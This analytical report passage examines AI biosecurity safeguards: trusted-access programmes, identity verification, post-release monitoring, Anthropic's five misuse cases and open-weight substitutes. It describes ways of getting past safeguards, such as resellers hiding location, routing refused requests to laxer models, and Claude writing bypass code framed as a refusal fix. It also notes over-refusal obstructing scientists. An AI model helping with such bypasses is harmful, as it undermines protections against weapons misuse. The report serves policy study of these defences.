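In the example safety case, the only evidence for several important claims is "expert assessment". The developer, which profits from the release, would normally choose the experts. An outside reviewer could ask how the experts reached their estimates and how much they disagreed, and could repeat some of the tests.

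The AI Security Institute (AISI) already does part of this work in Britain. Its team for chemical and biological risks studies both what models can do and how well technical safeguards work, according to a 2026 AISI job advertisement. In October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Government testers are well placed to judge whether a red team was skilled enough and whether the questions were realistic, but they cannot tell from a test before release how fast the company will repair a weakness six months later.

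The European Union has legal powers that a voluntary tester lacks. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks from them. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers were to start in August 2026. The Commission could use them to obtain a safety case and the evidence behind it. But the Act does not set an acceptable number of expected deaths or added successes, so a company and a regulator could agree on every number in a safety case and still disagree about whether the model should be on sale.

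An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works within the company and has continuing access to its models and records, could check claims that are hard to verify from outside. The evaluator could see whether the safeguards in use match those in the tests, when staff first learned of a jailbreak, and how long the repair took. In the worked example, these facts determine whether the risk stays below the threshold. The arrangement makes the evaluator less independent, because they depend on the company for access and may come to share its assumptions. The company should therefore not be able to end the arrangement or block publication because it dislikes a finding.

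The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will mostly do work other than reviewing companies' safeguards. The government announced the lab in October 2026 as part of a £165 million programme, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government's description, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says that the lab will begin by working on earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It does not mention reviewing safeguards. Hindustan Times says that the lab also aims to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's text does not put it that way, and Eastern Eye reported that further details of the remit had yet to emerge.

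Clymer and colleagues leave society's defences out of their example safety case but note that the uplift model can include them. If better detection and treatment halved the damage from a successful attack, the estimated harm would fall by half, just as it would if half as many attackers got past the safeguards. Before counting a defence such as a vaccine programme, a developer would need evidence that it was working, not just that it had been announced.

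The government plans to set up the lab as an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, mainly in credits for using their models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes Britain as trying to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulating AI. Company support is unlikely to compromise research on vaccines. But if the lab later began reviewing safeguards, it would be judging two of its largest supporters, and it would need a way to keep testing their models even if they withdrew their credits.

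## Giving verified scientists wider access

A developer may be able to justify releasing a capable model with broad limits, but those limits prevent virologists and drug developers from using it for much of their work. Under trusted access, the developer lifts some of the limits only for people it has vetted.

Scientists without such access can miss out on a lot of useful help. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, designed proteins to bind to 12 targets. Nearly half of the designs worked when two outside organisations tested them, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. The public version, Fable 5.1, sends this kind of request to a weaker model.

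### What verification adds

A filter that reads only the text of a request cannot distinguish a vaccine developer from an attacker who asks the same question. Wybitul argues that AI developers can get the missing information by checking who the user is, since an identity, employer or government certificate is harder to fake than an explanation in a chat.

Suppose 10,000 people ask the same dual-use question and ten of them mean harm. If the developer checks credentials, and 80 per cent of honest users pass but only 10 per cent of attackers do, then 7,992 honest users and one attacker get an answer. The check is useful only because honest users pass it much more often than attackers do. A stricter check would keep out more attackers, but it would also turn away more honest scientists who lack the right credentials.

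### The access-control framework

Wybitul proposes that the developer and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge by subject and risk, then decide what a user must prove to see each category. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, some laboratory protocols require proof of identity, and the most sensitive material requires a biosafety certificate.

When the model produces an answer, the system classifies it and looks up the user's credentials. If the credentials are missing, the system withholds the answer and shows the user which check to complete. If the classification is uncertain, the system can log more detail and review the answer before releasing it.

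Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user and are mainly meant to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. A government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens is evidence that someone has been trained and has a professional need for the information.

Wybitul says that verification can be a strict improvement if the developer requires it only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Scientists who do not want to be verified are no worse off, and the rest gain a way to get those requests answered. This is right about usefulness but less certain about safety, because an attacker who passes the check may also benefit from each refusal the developer lifts. Wybitul expects strict requirements to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers but has not tested this.

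A developer could also require verification for questions that its model now answers for anyone. This would make it harder to get help with a harmful project by splitting it into innocent-looking questions, but it would also inconvenience honest users.

Even with verification, the system needs a classifier to recognise restricted content before it can ask for credentials, so an attacker who fools the classifier is never asked for them. Wybitul suggests storing sensitive knowledge in separate modules of the model, which would run only for authorised users. An attacker who avoided detection by keeping a module from switching on would lose the knowledge inside it. He calls the idea entirely theoretical. Training a separate model for each level of access would be more secure than a filter, but he considers it impractical because a company might need dozens of versions.

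### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI began with a small programme for selected institutions that already had service agreements with it. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the system still blocks help with weapons and other acute risks. OpenAI also monitors these users for abuse.

OpenAI now offers organisations two levels of access. Trusted Access for Biology Research covers its main models, and GPT-Rosalind is for organisations that need its most capable biology models. For the main models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, the authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits its mission. They may use the models only for the work described in the approved application, which can include vaccine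 development, genome analysis or supervised teaching.

Under the terms, the organisation must also declare which security controls it has, from a list that includes channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI relies mostly on the applicant's own declarations, although it can ask for supporting documents and can end access if the declarations are false.

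GPT-Rosalind started in April 2026 as a specialised model for US business customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the first organisations the company worked with, and says that eligible organisations worldwide could apply from September 11. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, so the main difference now is that vetted users face looser limits.

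Rosalind Biodefense gives free access to teams working on defences such as outbreak detection, epidemic modelling and vaccines. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names early partners including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Defensive work can itself be dangerous, so under OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, broadly meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. OpenAI can also narrow or revoke a partner's access.

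### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers in May 2025. It said its staff vetted them by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies and how it protected its information. When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, only some biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing, a separate programme for selected partners, could use it, HLTH (2026) reported. Other biologists and chemists had to use the weaker Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

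The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, is meant to open this access to more people. It had enrolled its first participants by September 1, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models that have looser biology limits but keep their other safeguards. Vetted users still face biology checks. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article from a life-sciences consultancy, cites Anthropic's technical guide as saying that Mythos 5.1 still runs classifiers for the same categories as Fable 5.

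Removing the safeguards from a weaker model may help scientists almost as much as giving them the strongest one. On a protein-design test, Anthropic reports a score of 85.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6 per cent for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The gap may be wider on other tasks. But if it is usually this small, a developer should vet users of the weaker model without safeguards nearly as carefully as users of the strongest one, since an attacker would gain almost as much from it.

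The table compares the four programmes.

| Programme | Who can apply | What users get | What stays restricted or monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | Main models for approved biology work | Any use outside the approved application |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Eligible organisations worldwide | The most capable biology models, with fewer refusals | Weapons requests; use by anyone not approved |
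| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Qualified teams worldwide with defensive projects | Free use of GPT-Rosalind | Weapons requests; dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life-science professionals; US organisations only in September 2026 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology limits | Other safeguards; Mythos conversations kept for 30 days by default |

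Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to monitor them for safety. It is also introducing a system that stores and automatically checks the data on the customer's own infrastructure. By default, the customer rather than Anthropic carries out any human review. Drug companies have good reason to want this, since their questions may reveal valuable research, but the arrangement relies on each customer to investigate its own staff.

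Google DeepMind's approach to misuse also includes vetted access, but Google does not appear to have announced a comparable programme that gives biologists looser limits on its Gemini models.

### Missing figures and outside checks

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people or organisations have applied to these programmes, how many were accepted, or how long they waited. An ordinary university laboratory can learn little about its chances from the names of a few large partners. OpenAI reviews biodefence proposals as they arrive but gives no deadline for a decision. Anthropic says it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but that figure does not show how many biologists have joined the Life Sciences Verification Program.

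There also appears to be no published independent assessment of how well any of these programmes screens its users. Outside scrutiny of the underlying models is patchy. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found no disclosed third-party assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although Anthropic had given outsiders a similar version of the model to examine for other risks. IntuitionLabs, by contrast, reports that SecureBio had seen an unredacted version of an Anthropic risk assessment and 110 pages of supporting material. The two sources may be describing different assessments. In either case, a review of what the model can do would not show whether Anthropic gives access to the right people.

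Testing the screening would not be difficult in principle. With the developer's permission, an outside group could submit applications from invented laboratories and count how many the developer approved. It could also submit applications from real but little-known laboratories and count how many were rejected. The developer would learn both error rates without anyone asking the model a dangerous question.

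### Insiders and stolen accounts

A respected institution can employ someone who means harm. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists over work that could support such weapons. One flagged user was affiliated with a military research institute, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the scientists' intentions were hard to judge, and neither account indicates that any of them had trusted access. But some of them might well have gained it if the only requirement were working at a real research institute.

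Verification is weakest against the attackers who could gain most from an unrestricted model. The ten attackers in the earlier example might be nine novices and one trained scientist who is ten times as likely as each novice to succeed. A check that stopped all nine novices but admitted the scientist would stop 90 per cent of the attackers but remove only about 47 per cent of the danger. The scientist may also get more help than before, because verified accounts have looser limits than public ones.

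Defenders of trusted access can reply that a verified insider is no longer anonymous. The institution has agreed to watch for misuse, the developer can keep records, and investigators know whom to question. Most people with a career to lose would take the risk of being caught seriously. Someone prepared to die or go to prison might not, and a state programme could approve its own scientists' applications and vouch for them later. A government's intelligence about an institution is probably more useful for detecting such programmes than the institution's own paperwork, which is one good reason for Anthropic to work with the US government.

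Vetted users still face some blocks, so an insider who openly asks for help with a weapon should get a refusal. An insider whose harmful project looks like approved research is harder to stop, because a classifier set to allow that research will often miss it. Limiting each team to the project it described would help, since a question far outside the project would stand out. OpenAI's terms impose this limit, but the company has not published how closely it compares actual use with the approved application.

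Shared and stolen accounts are easier to deal with. A developer can tie access to named people and approved computers, and watch for logins from unusual locations or at unusual hours. The customer's duty to report a suspected theft within 24 hours limits the damage only if someone notices the theft. A thief who needs only a few answers could collect them in an afternoon, so the developer's monitoring has to detect the theft without waiting for the customer to report it.

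### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Large companies already have security staff, lawyers and background checks. A five-person university group may have none of these, and appointing someone to manage insider threats could take time from research. OpenAI's biology terms also require customers to cover certain costs if someone breaks the rules using their access and a third party makes a claim. The terms exempt only government bodies that cannot legally agree to this requirement. A drug company can insure against these costs more easily than a small laboratory.

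Well-trained scientists may also lack access because their country has no certificate that an American company recognises. Wybitul recommends that developers work with regional authorities and review applications by hand where formal credentials are missing. GPT-Rosalind's worldwide launch was an improvement, but an organisation still has to be "eligible". Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to admit more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

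Free access could remove part of the financial barrier. OpenAI invites academic, non-profit and small or medium-sized company teams to apply to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, and favours projects that will share their results widely. This helps a team tracking outbreaks, but not one that studies a rare metabolic disease and cannot afford the paid service.

Admitting more scientists increases the risk that an approved user will misuse the system. If, hypothetically, one approved user in 100,000 turned to serious misuse each year, there would be an average of one case every 20 years in a programme with 5,000 users and one every two years in a programme with 50,000. The actual rate may be different, but the number of cases will grow with the programme unless the developer improves its screening or monitoring. Developers could first give small laboratories a narrower version that lifts limits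 only for the task they need. For example, a group designing enzymes for industry does not need looser limits on virology.

Universities could also share a single national centre that verifies scientists, provides a secure environment and investigates alerts for many small laboratories. This would spread the cost, but a mistake or break-in at the centre could expose every laboratory's access.

### Companies as gatekeepers

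OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's biology access "in its sole discretion". It can also change the terms by posting a new version, and it gives rejected biodefence applicants no detailed feedback, citing the number of applications. A company needs to act quickly when it suspects misuse, so the power to suspend access immediately is reasonable. Permanent exclusion without reasons or an appeal is much harder to justify, particularly if the scientist's competitors still have access.

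Companies may also have a financial interest in which scientists get access. Anthropic has built its own biology laboratory and said in June that it intended to start drug programmes, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*. The company said that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery and that its drug work would focus on areas that traditional companies find unprofitable. Even so, it could have to assess a future rival's application, which would describe the rival's research plans. Separating the staff who review applications from those who develop drugs would reduce this conflict.

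A developer can fairly defend vetting on the grounds that it is responsible for its product and would otherwise have to refuse everyone, but this does not establish that the company should be the only gatekeeper. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked the scientists voluntarily, with no legal requirement to do so. Another company is therefore free to give almost anyone access.

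Government involvement means that companies don't decide alone who gets access, but it doesn't necessarily make the decisions fairer. After the export-control order in June, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations only once the US government approved. Officials may know more than a company does about foreign weapons programmes, but they may also exclude good scientists for reasons of trade or diplomacy. A public body could instead set the admission criteria and hear appeals, while companies verify applicants and cut off access in an emergency. Scientists could then complain to someone other than their supplier, and every developer would have to meet the same minimum standard.

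## Watching real use after release

Developers keep watching how people use a model after its release, because an identity check doesn't establish what a person will do over the following months, and most users of a public model haven't passed one. This monitoring exposes projects spread over many requests or accounts. It also gives developers evidence about the number, skill and patience of real attackers, which they would otherwise have to guess. In a risk report, Anthropic lists monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response as separate protections, alongside the classifiers that act during a conversation.

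### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company usually handles misuse of Claude. Its investigators learn of suspicious activity from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners or public sources. They work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they are. The company then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies, and sometimes informs governments or the public. OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules on biology, and it suspends accounts and involves the police "when appropriate", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*.

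In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing research that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. Although the classifier had stopped every related exchange, reviewers opened an investigation because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute. They had to look beyond the blocked request to learn that it came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

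### Five cases from Anthropic

This was the first of five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. In all five, people bypassed regional restrictions to use Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it.

| Research | Who was using Claude | What the limits did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more harmful | A platform for life scientists | Blocked the grant request, but Claude later helped edit research outputs |
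| How bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher, over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | One customer of a reseller | Allowed Opus 5 to draft a full grant application |
| A collection of venom molecules, and software to optimise them | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Allowed most of the work |
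| Computer redesign of toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Allowed most of the work |

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says its classifiers had kept the work off its stronger models, and that the help was therefore limited and mainly clerical. The classifiers plausibly had this effect, though the researcher may also have chosen those models because they were cheap. "Clerical" seems too mild, since Claude helped plan studies and prioritise experiments. Still, these models could not do expert-level biology, so the researcher probably gained much less than they would have from a stronger model.

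In the orthopoxvirus case, Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan in about an hour. The stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not trigger. Anthropic acknowledges that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to strengthen one. By August, Opus 5 was also Fable 5's fallback, so a scientist whose request was refused by Fable 5 could have received help from the model that drafted this application.

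The two toxin projects passed Anthropic's narrow classifier because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these were trained researchers studying new compounds, largely for medical purposes. The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports. The researcher may have had a sinister motive, or may have been keeping unpublished work secret, which is ordinary.

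Anthropic banned the accounts in the fourth and fifth cases for breaking its regional rules, and does not say that the biology itself broke a rule. Someone doing the same work in a country where Claude is available might have kept their account. The two bans are therefore evidence that Anthropic can enforce a geographical restriction, which is easier than recognising dangerous research.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all 35 as potentially concerning, which goes further than Anthropic did. The search shows that scientists at such institutions regularly use Claude despite the restrictions. A rate of misuse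 can't be calculated from it because Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 it considered concerning or how many institutions it had looked for.

### Resellers and returning users

Resellers make monitoring harder because one account can have many users. They open accounts in bulk, often with false identities or stolen payment details, and sell access to people who cannot or do not want to buy it directly. The account in the orthopoxvirus case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If one customer's project takes 60 messages out of 20,000, it is only 0.3 per cent of the account's activity, and a reviewer looking for accounts with unusually many questions about viruses may miss it. Banning the account also cuts off any customers who were doing nothing wrong, while the customer who caused the ban can go to another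 reseller.

Anthropic's action against the chikungunya platform was unusually thorough. It banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that disguised the users' location, and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform again from ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and its customers still had access to Claude through other suppliers. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that it disrupted every operation it described, but it disrupted this one only briefly.

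How much protection monitoring provides depends heavily on how long bans last. In the earlier example, an attacker who needed 30 answers from a filter that let through 1 per cent of requests had only about a 5 per cent chance of getting them, because one block in 1,000 led to a permanent ban. If bans instead last three days, a determined attacker can expect about three of them, which would delay them by about nine days but not stop them.

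The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and included a test that failed if a request Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals. A biology classifier would be unlikely to flag a programming task like this, so a developer also has to watch for software built to get around its limits. Anthropic will also see fewer of the requests that Claude would refuse, because they now go elsewhere. A fall in blocked requests could therefore mean that an attacker has given up or that they have moved to a company that watches less closely.

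### Unknown intent and missing cases

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm or was building a weapon. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya case in Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls to get help with significant dual-use work, but not as evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

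A scientist's own intentions may not reveal whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's purpose. An honest answer from such a scientist would have misled an investigator. But the same reasoning can make any state laboratory look suspicious, so investigators need some evidence about the programme beyond its state funding.

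Some outside readers were more certain than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson thinks the only reason to do the chikungunya work today is to threaten or cause harm. In *Anthropic Park*, he also takes the quick return after the ban as a sign of a hidden agenda. That inference is weak, because the platform's operator is the one who returned, and an operator with paying customers has a commercial reason to do so. He is more puzzled by the bird flu project, since other scientists published similar research more than a decade ago.

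Outsiders cannot check any of this, because without names or records they cannot ask the scientists for their side or judge whether Anthropic read the conversations fairly. Combs quotes an X user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Weber and another reviewer, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, saw the report in advance, but reading a report is a much weaker check than examining the conversations behind it. Governments and rival companies received some of the findings and may be able to confirm parts of them.

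Anthropic also had something to gain from looking vigilant. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was planning to go public that autumn and that its report came out two days after a researcher announced his resignation over safety. However, a company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left out the operator's return and the hour of help from Opus 5. Those admissions make the account more credible, but they don't show how many worse cases, if any, Anthropic omitted.

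The company chose its examples for being notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample. They may also reflect what is easiest to detect. In every case, someone disguised their location, which gives investigators a clue unrelated to biology. A scientist misusing an ordinary account at an American university would leave no such clue. None of the five cases involved a novice, which could mean that the classifiers work, that few novices try, or that the company left such cases out because they were less novel.

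A low count of misuse cases is reassuring only if the developer knows how many it misses. It could estimate this by having staff run realistic but harmless imitations of misuse from ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team. Suppose staff run 40 of these projects and the team finds ten, or a quarter. If the team has also found five real projects, the true number may be about 20. This assumes that real attackers are as easy to find as the staff imitating them. Skilled attackers are probably harder to find, so the true number is probably higher.

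Anthropic has published broader data on cyber misuse, based on 832 accounts it banned over a year, and used the results to improve its classifiers. A similar study of biology bans could report the number of accounts banned, the time from first suspicious request to ban, and the share of banned users who came back, without naming any scientist or biological agent.

### Whether only trusted access is safe

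Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, because a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in technical dual-use work. Developers also need information about the account and the institution behind it, and enough stored data to notice misuse.

The cases support the first part of this argument. Three projects with dual-use potential got through a narrow filter because they fell outside what it was meant to block, so a more accurate version would also have let them through. A developer's remaining options are to block the whole field for everyone, as on Fable 5, or to choose which scientists to admit.

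The cases provide much less evidence that trusted access would be safe, because they do not show how well vetting works against people like these. The resellers' persistence also suggests that approved accounts would become worth stealing or renting.

It is also unclear which models count as "frontier". Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for vetted users, but the third case involved Opus 5, which was generally available. If the orthopoxvirus application is a reason to require vetting, that reason applies to Opus 5 too. Vetting everyone who wants this kind of help from an ordinary model would affect far more students and scientists than the current programmes do.

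Weber agrees with Anthropic's conclusion and goes further. He says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited weapons, so the United States must deny their researchers access to such capable models. Restricting access by nationality would be simple to administer, but it would also exclude the civilian scientists who accounted for most of the 35 research efforts, and it would do nothing about a dangerous researcher in a friendly country.

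Other critics object to leaving these decisions to companies. Representative Greg Casar said the United States was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams. Gounder sees gaps in the rules for AI, the screening of DNA orders, and federal rules for risky research. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). These proposals would complement vetting. In the chikungunya case, a rule that applied to every AI company would have mattered more than better vetting at Anthropic, because the operator had already arranged to use its competitors.

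### What other companies have disclosed

Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no private company had previously published evidence that its platform may have been misused to develop biological weapons. The closest comparison is a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026, which relied largely on current and former employees of AI companies. Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* and other accounts of the investigation. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

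Some people got usable answers. Pearl (2026) recounts in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some to be accurate, and that the instructions were simple enough for a high school student to follow. The Decoder adds that staff kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, that OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn, and that executives did not want it to refuse too often because refusals would hinder health researchers. The 2025 laboratory trial showed that having an accurate answer is still far from having a working weapon. But the problematic answers were to openly dangerous questions, which a filter should be able to catch.

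OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have found very different people. Anthropic's cases involve professionals whose requests looked like normal research, whereas many of the ChatGPT users said plainly what they wanted. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that someone is unsophisticated, but some people may have been curious or testing the chatbot. Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* says it was unclear whether similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok were real attempts or tests of the systems' limits.

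OpenAI banned the ChatGPT users but did not tell the police. US law does not generally require it to, and the company says it reports conversations that reveal an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Such a threshold is reasonable, because reporting every alarming question would expose novelists and worried parents to investigation. It is harder to defend in a case Realitatea describes, in which a user obtained details about a poison and then referred to killing their parents, because a banned user can open another account and only the police can find out whether the person has bought anything.

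Police sometimes find evidence in chat logs themselves. Inc., citing The Indian Express, reports that officials in India recovered evidence from the ChatGPT history of a doctor they had arrested over an alleged plot to use a plant toxin.

OpenAI's publications on misuse have focused on subjects other than biology. Its February 2026 report covered scams and influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns propaganda. Google has published on attempts to copy its models' abilities, but neither it nor xAI appears to have released case studies of biological misuse. Their silence could reflect good safeguards, poor monitoring, or a decision not to publish.

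### Privacy and data retention

A company can look for patterns over time only if it keeps some record of what people asked. Many business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the supplier does not store their questions or the model's answers. Hospitals and drug companies have good reasons to want this, but the chikungunya platform used it to hide its customers' requests. After the bans, those customers continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic therefore says that basic data retention is necessary for safe access to advanced biology.

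Storing the conversations of people who use such models for biology would mean storing a lot of unpublished research. Anthropic says that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude and that these can help others prepare for biological threats. This is useful if the secret concerns a weapons programme, but an honest scientist may be alarmed to learn that a company studies such disclosures and sometimes passes findings to governments, especially if the company also does its own drug research. Clear rules on who may read a flagged conversation, and for what purpose, would make storing conversations easier to accept.

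A developer can keep different records for different lengths of time. A harmful project may last for months, so a 30-day record could contain only part of it. Keeping every conversation for a year would cover more of the project but expose far more private work to theft or misuse. The developer could instead delete the text after 30 days and keep a short record of how often each account triggered the biology classifier. A reviewer would still see forty flags spread over six months but could no longer read the early requests to check whether they were harmless.

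Scientists who use a reseller to avoid an AI company's controls may have less privacy than the company's ordinary customers. Anthropic reports that resellers often save their users' conversations without permission and sell them to other AI developers as training data. The operator of a platform like the one in the chikungunya case could collect sensitive research from many laboratories, with no obligation to protect it and no one checking who buys it.

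## Models and tools that the limits do not cover

The operator of the chikungunya platform got round Claude's limits by sending biology requests to other companies' models. Critics cite this kind of behaviour as an objection to limits in general, arguing that if a refusal only sends attackers elsewhere, it inconveniences honest scientists without protecting anyone.

How much a limit achieves depends on the best substitute an attacker can find. In the earlier example of fallback, an attacker had a 1 per cent chance of success without AI, 3 per cent with a weaker model and 5 per cent with a stronger one. If a model like the weaker one is freely available, the attacker keeps a 3 per cent chance even when the stronger model's developer blocks every request. The developer's limits can therefore reduce the attacker's chance by at most two percentage points.

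### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to control. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the true lag may be longer than four months.

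Most other estimates are also longer. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 was released in January 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public and private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

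None of these figures is specific to biology, where there is less evidence. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, leading Chinese models do about as well as Western ones on tests of dual-use biology but have much less effective safeguards. Many of these Chinese models are open-weight. When SecureBio compared a pre-release GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open-weight models in April 2026, GPT-5.5 was the best or among the few best on tests of expert knowledge. Closed models probably still lead in biology, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months ahead they are.

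Open models have almost certainly passed the closed models of mid-2025. Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot AI published in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, 146.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 143.4 for Claude Opus 4. Those three closed models were among the ones that helped novices more than triple their accuracy in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The margins of error overlap, and the index is not a biology test, but similar help is probably now available from a model that no company controls. The laboratory trial of 2025 is somewhat reassuring, because novices with models of about the same generation did not do significantly better at lab work.

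### Refusals in open-weight models

Open-weight models also refuse less. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. Their refusal rates on dangerous questions ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate.

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse requests. Kimi K2.6, for example, refused nearly every prompt on RefusalBench. But users can remove such safeguards after downloading a model, so Kimi's refusals mainly affect people who use it as supplied, and may well obstruct more protein designers than attackers.

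Releasing a model openly also removes the outer layers of safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that monitoring, closing accounts and screening outputs all depend on the developer still running the model. Companies that host open models for paying customers could add their own classifiers and keep records. That would cover users who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves, but not a well-funded group that has it.

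### Filtering the training data

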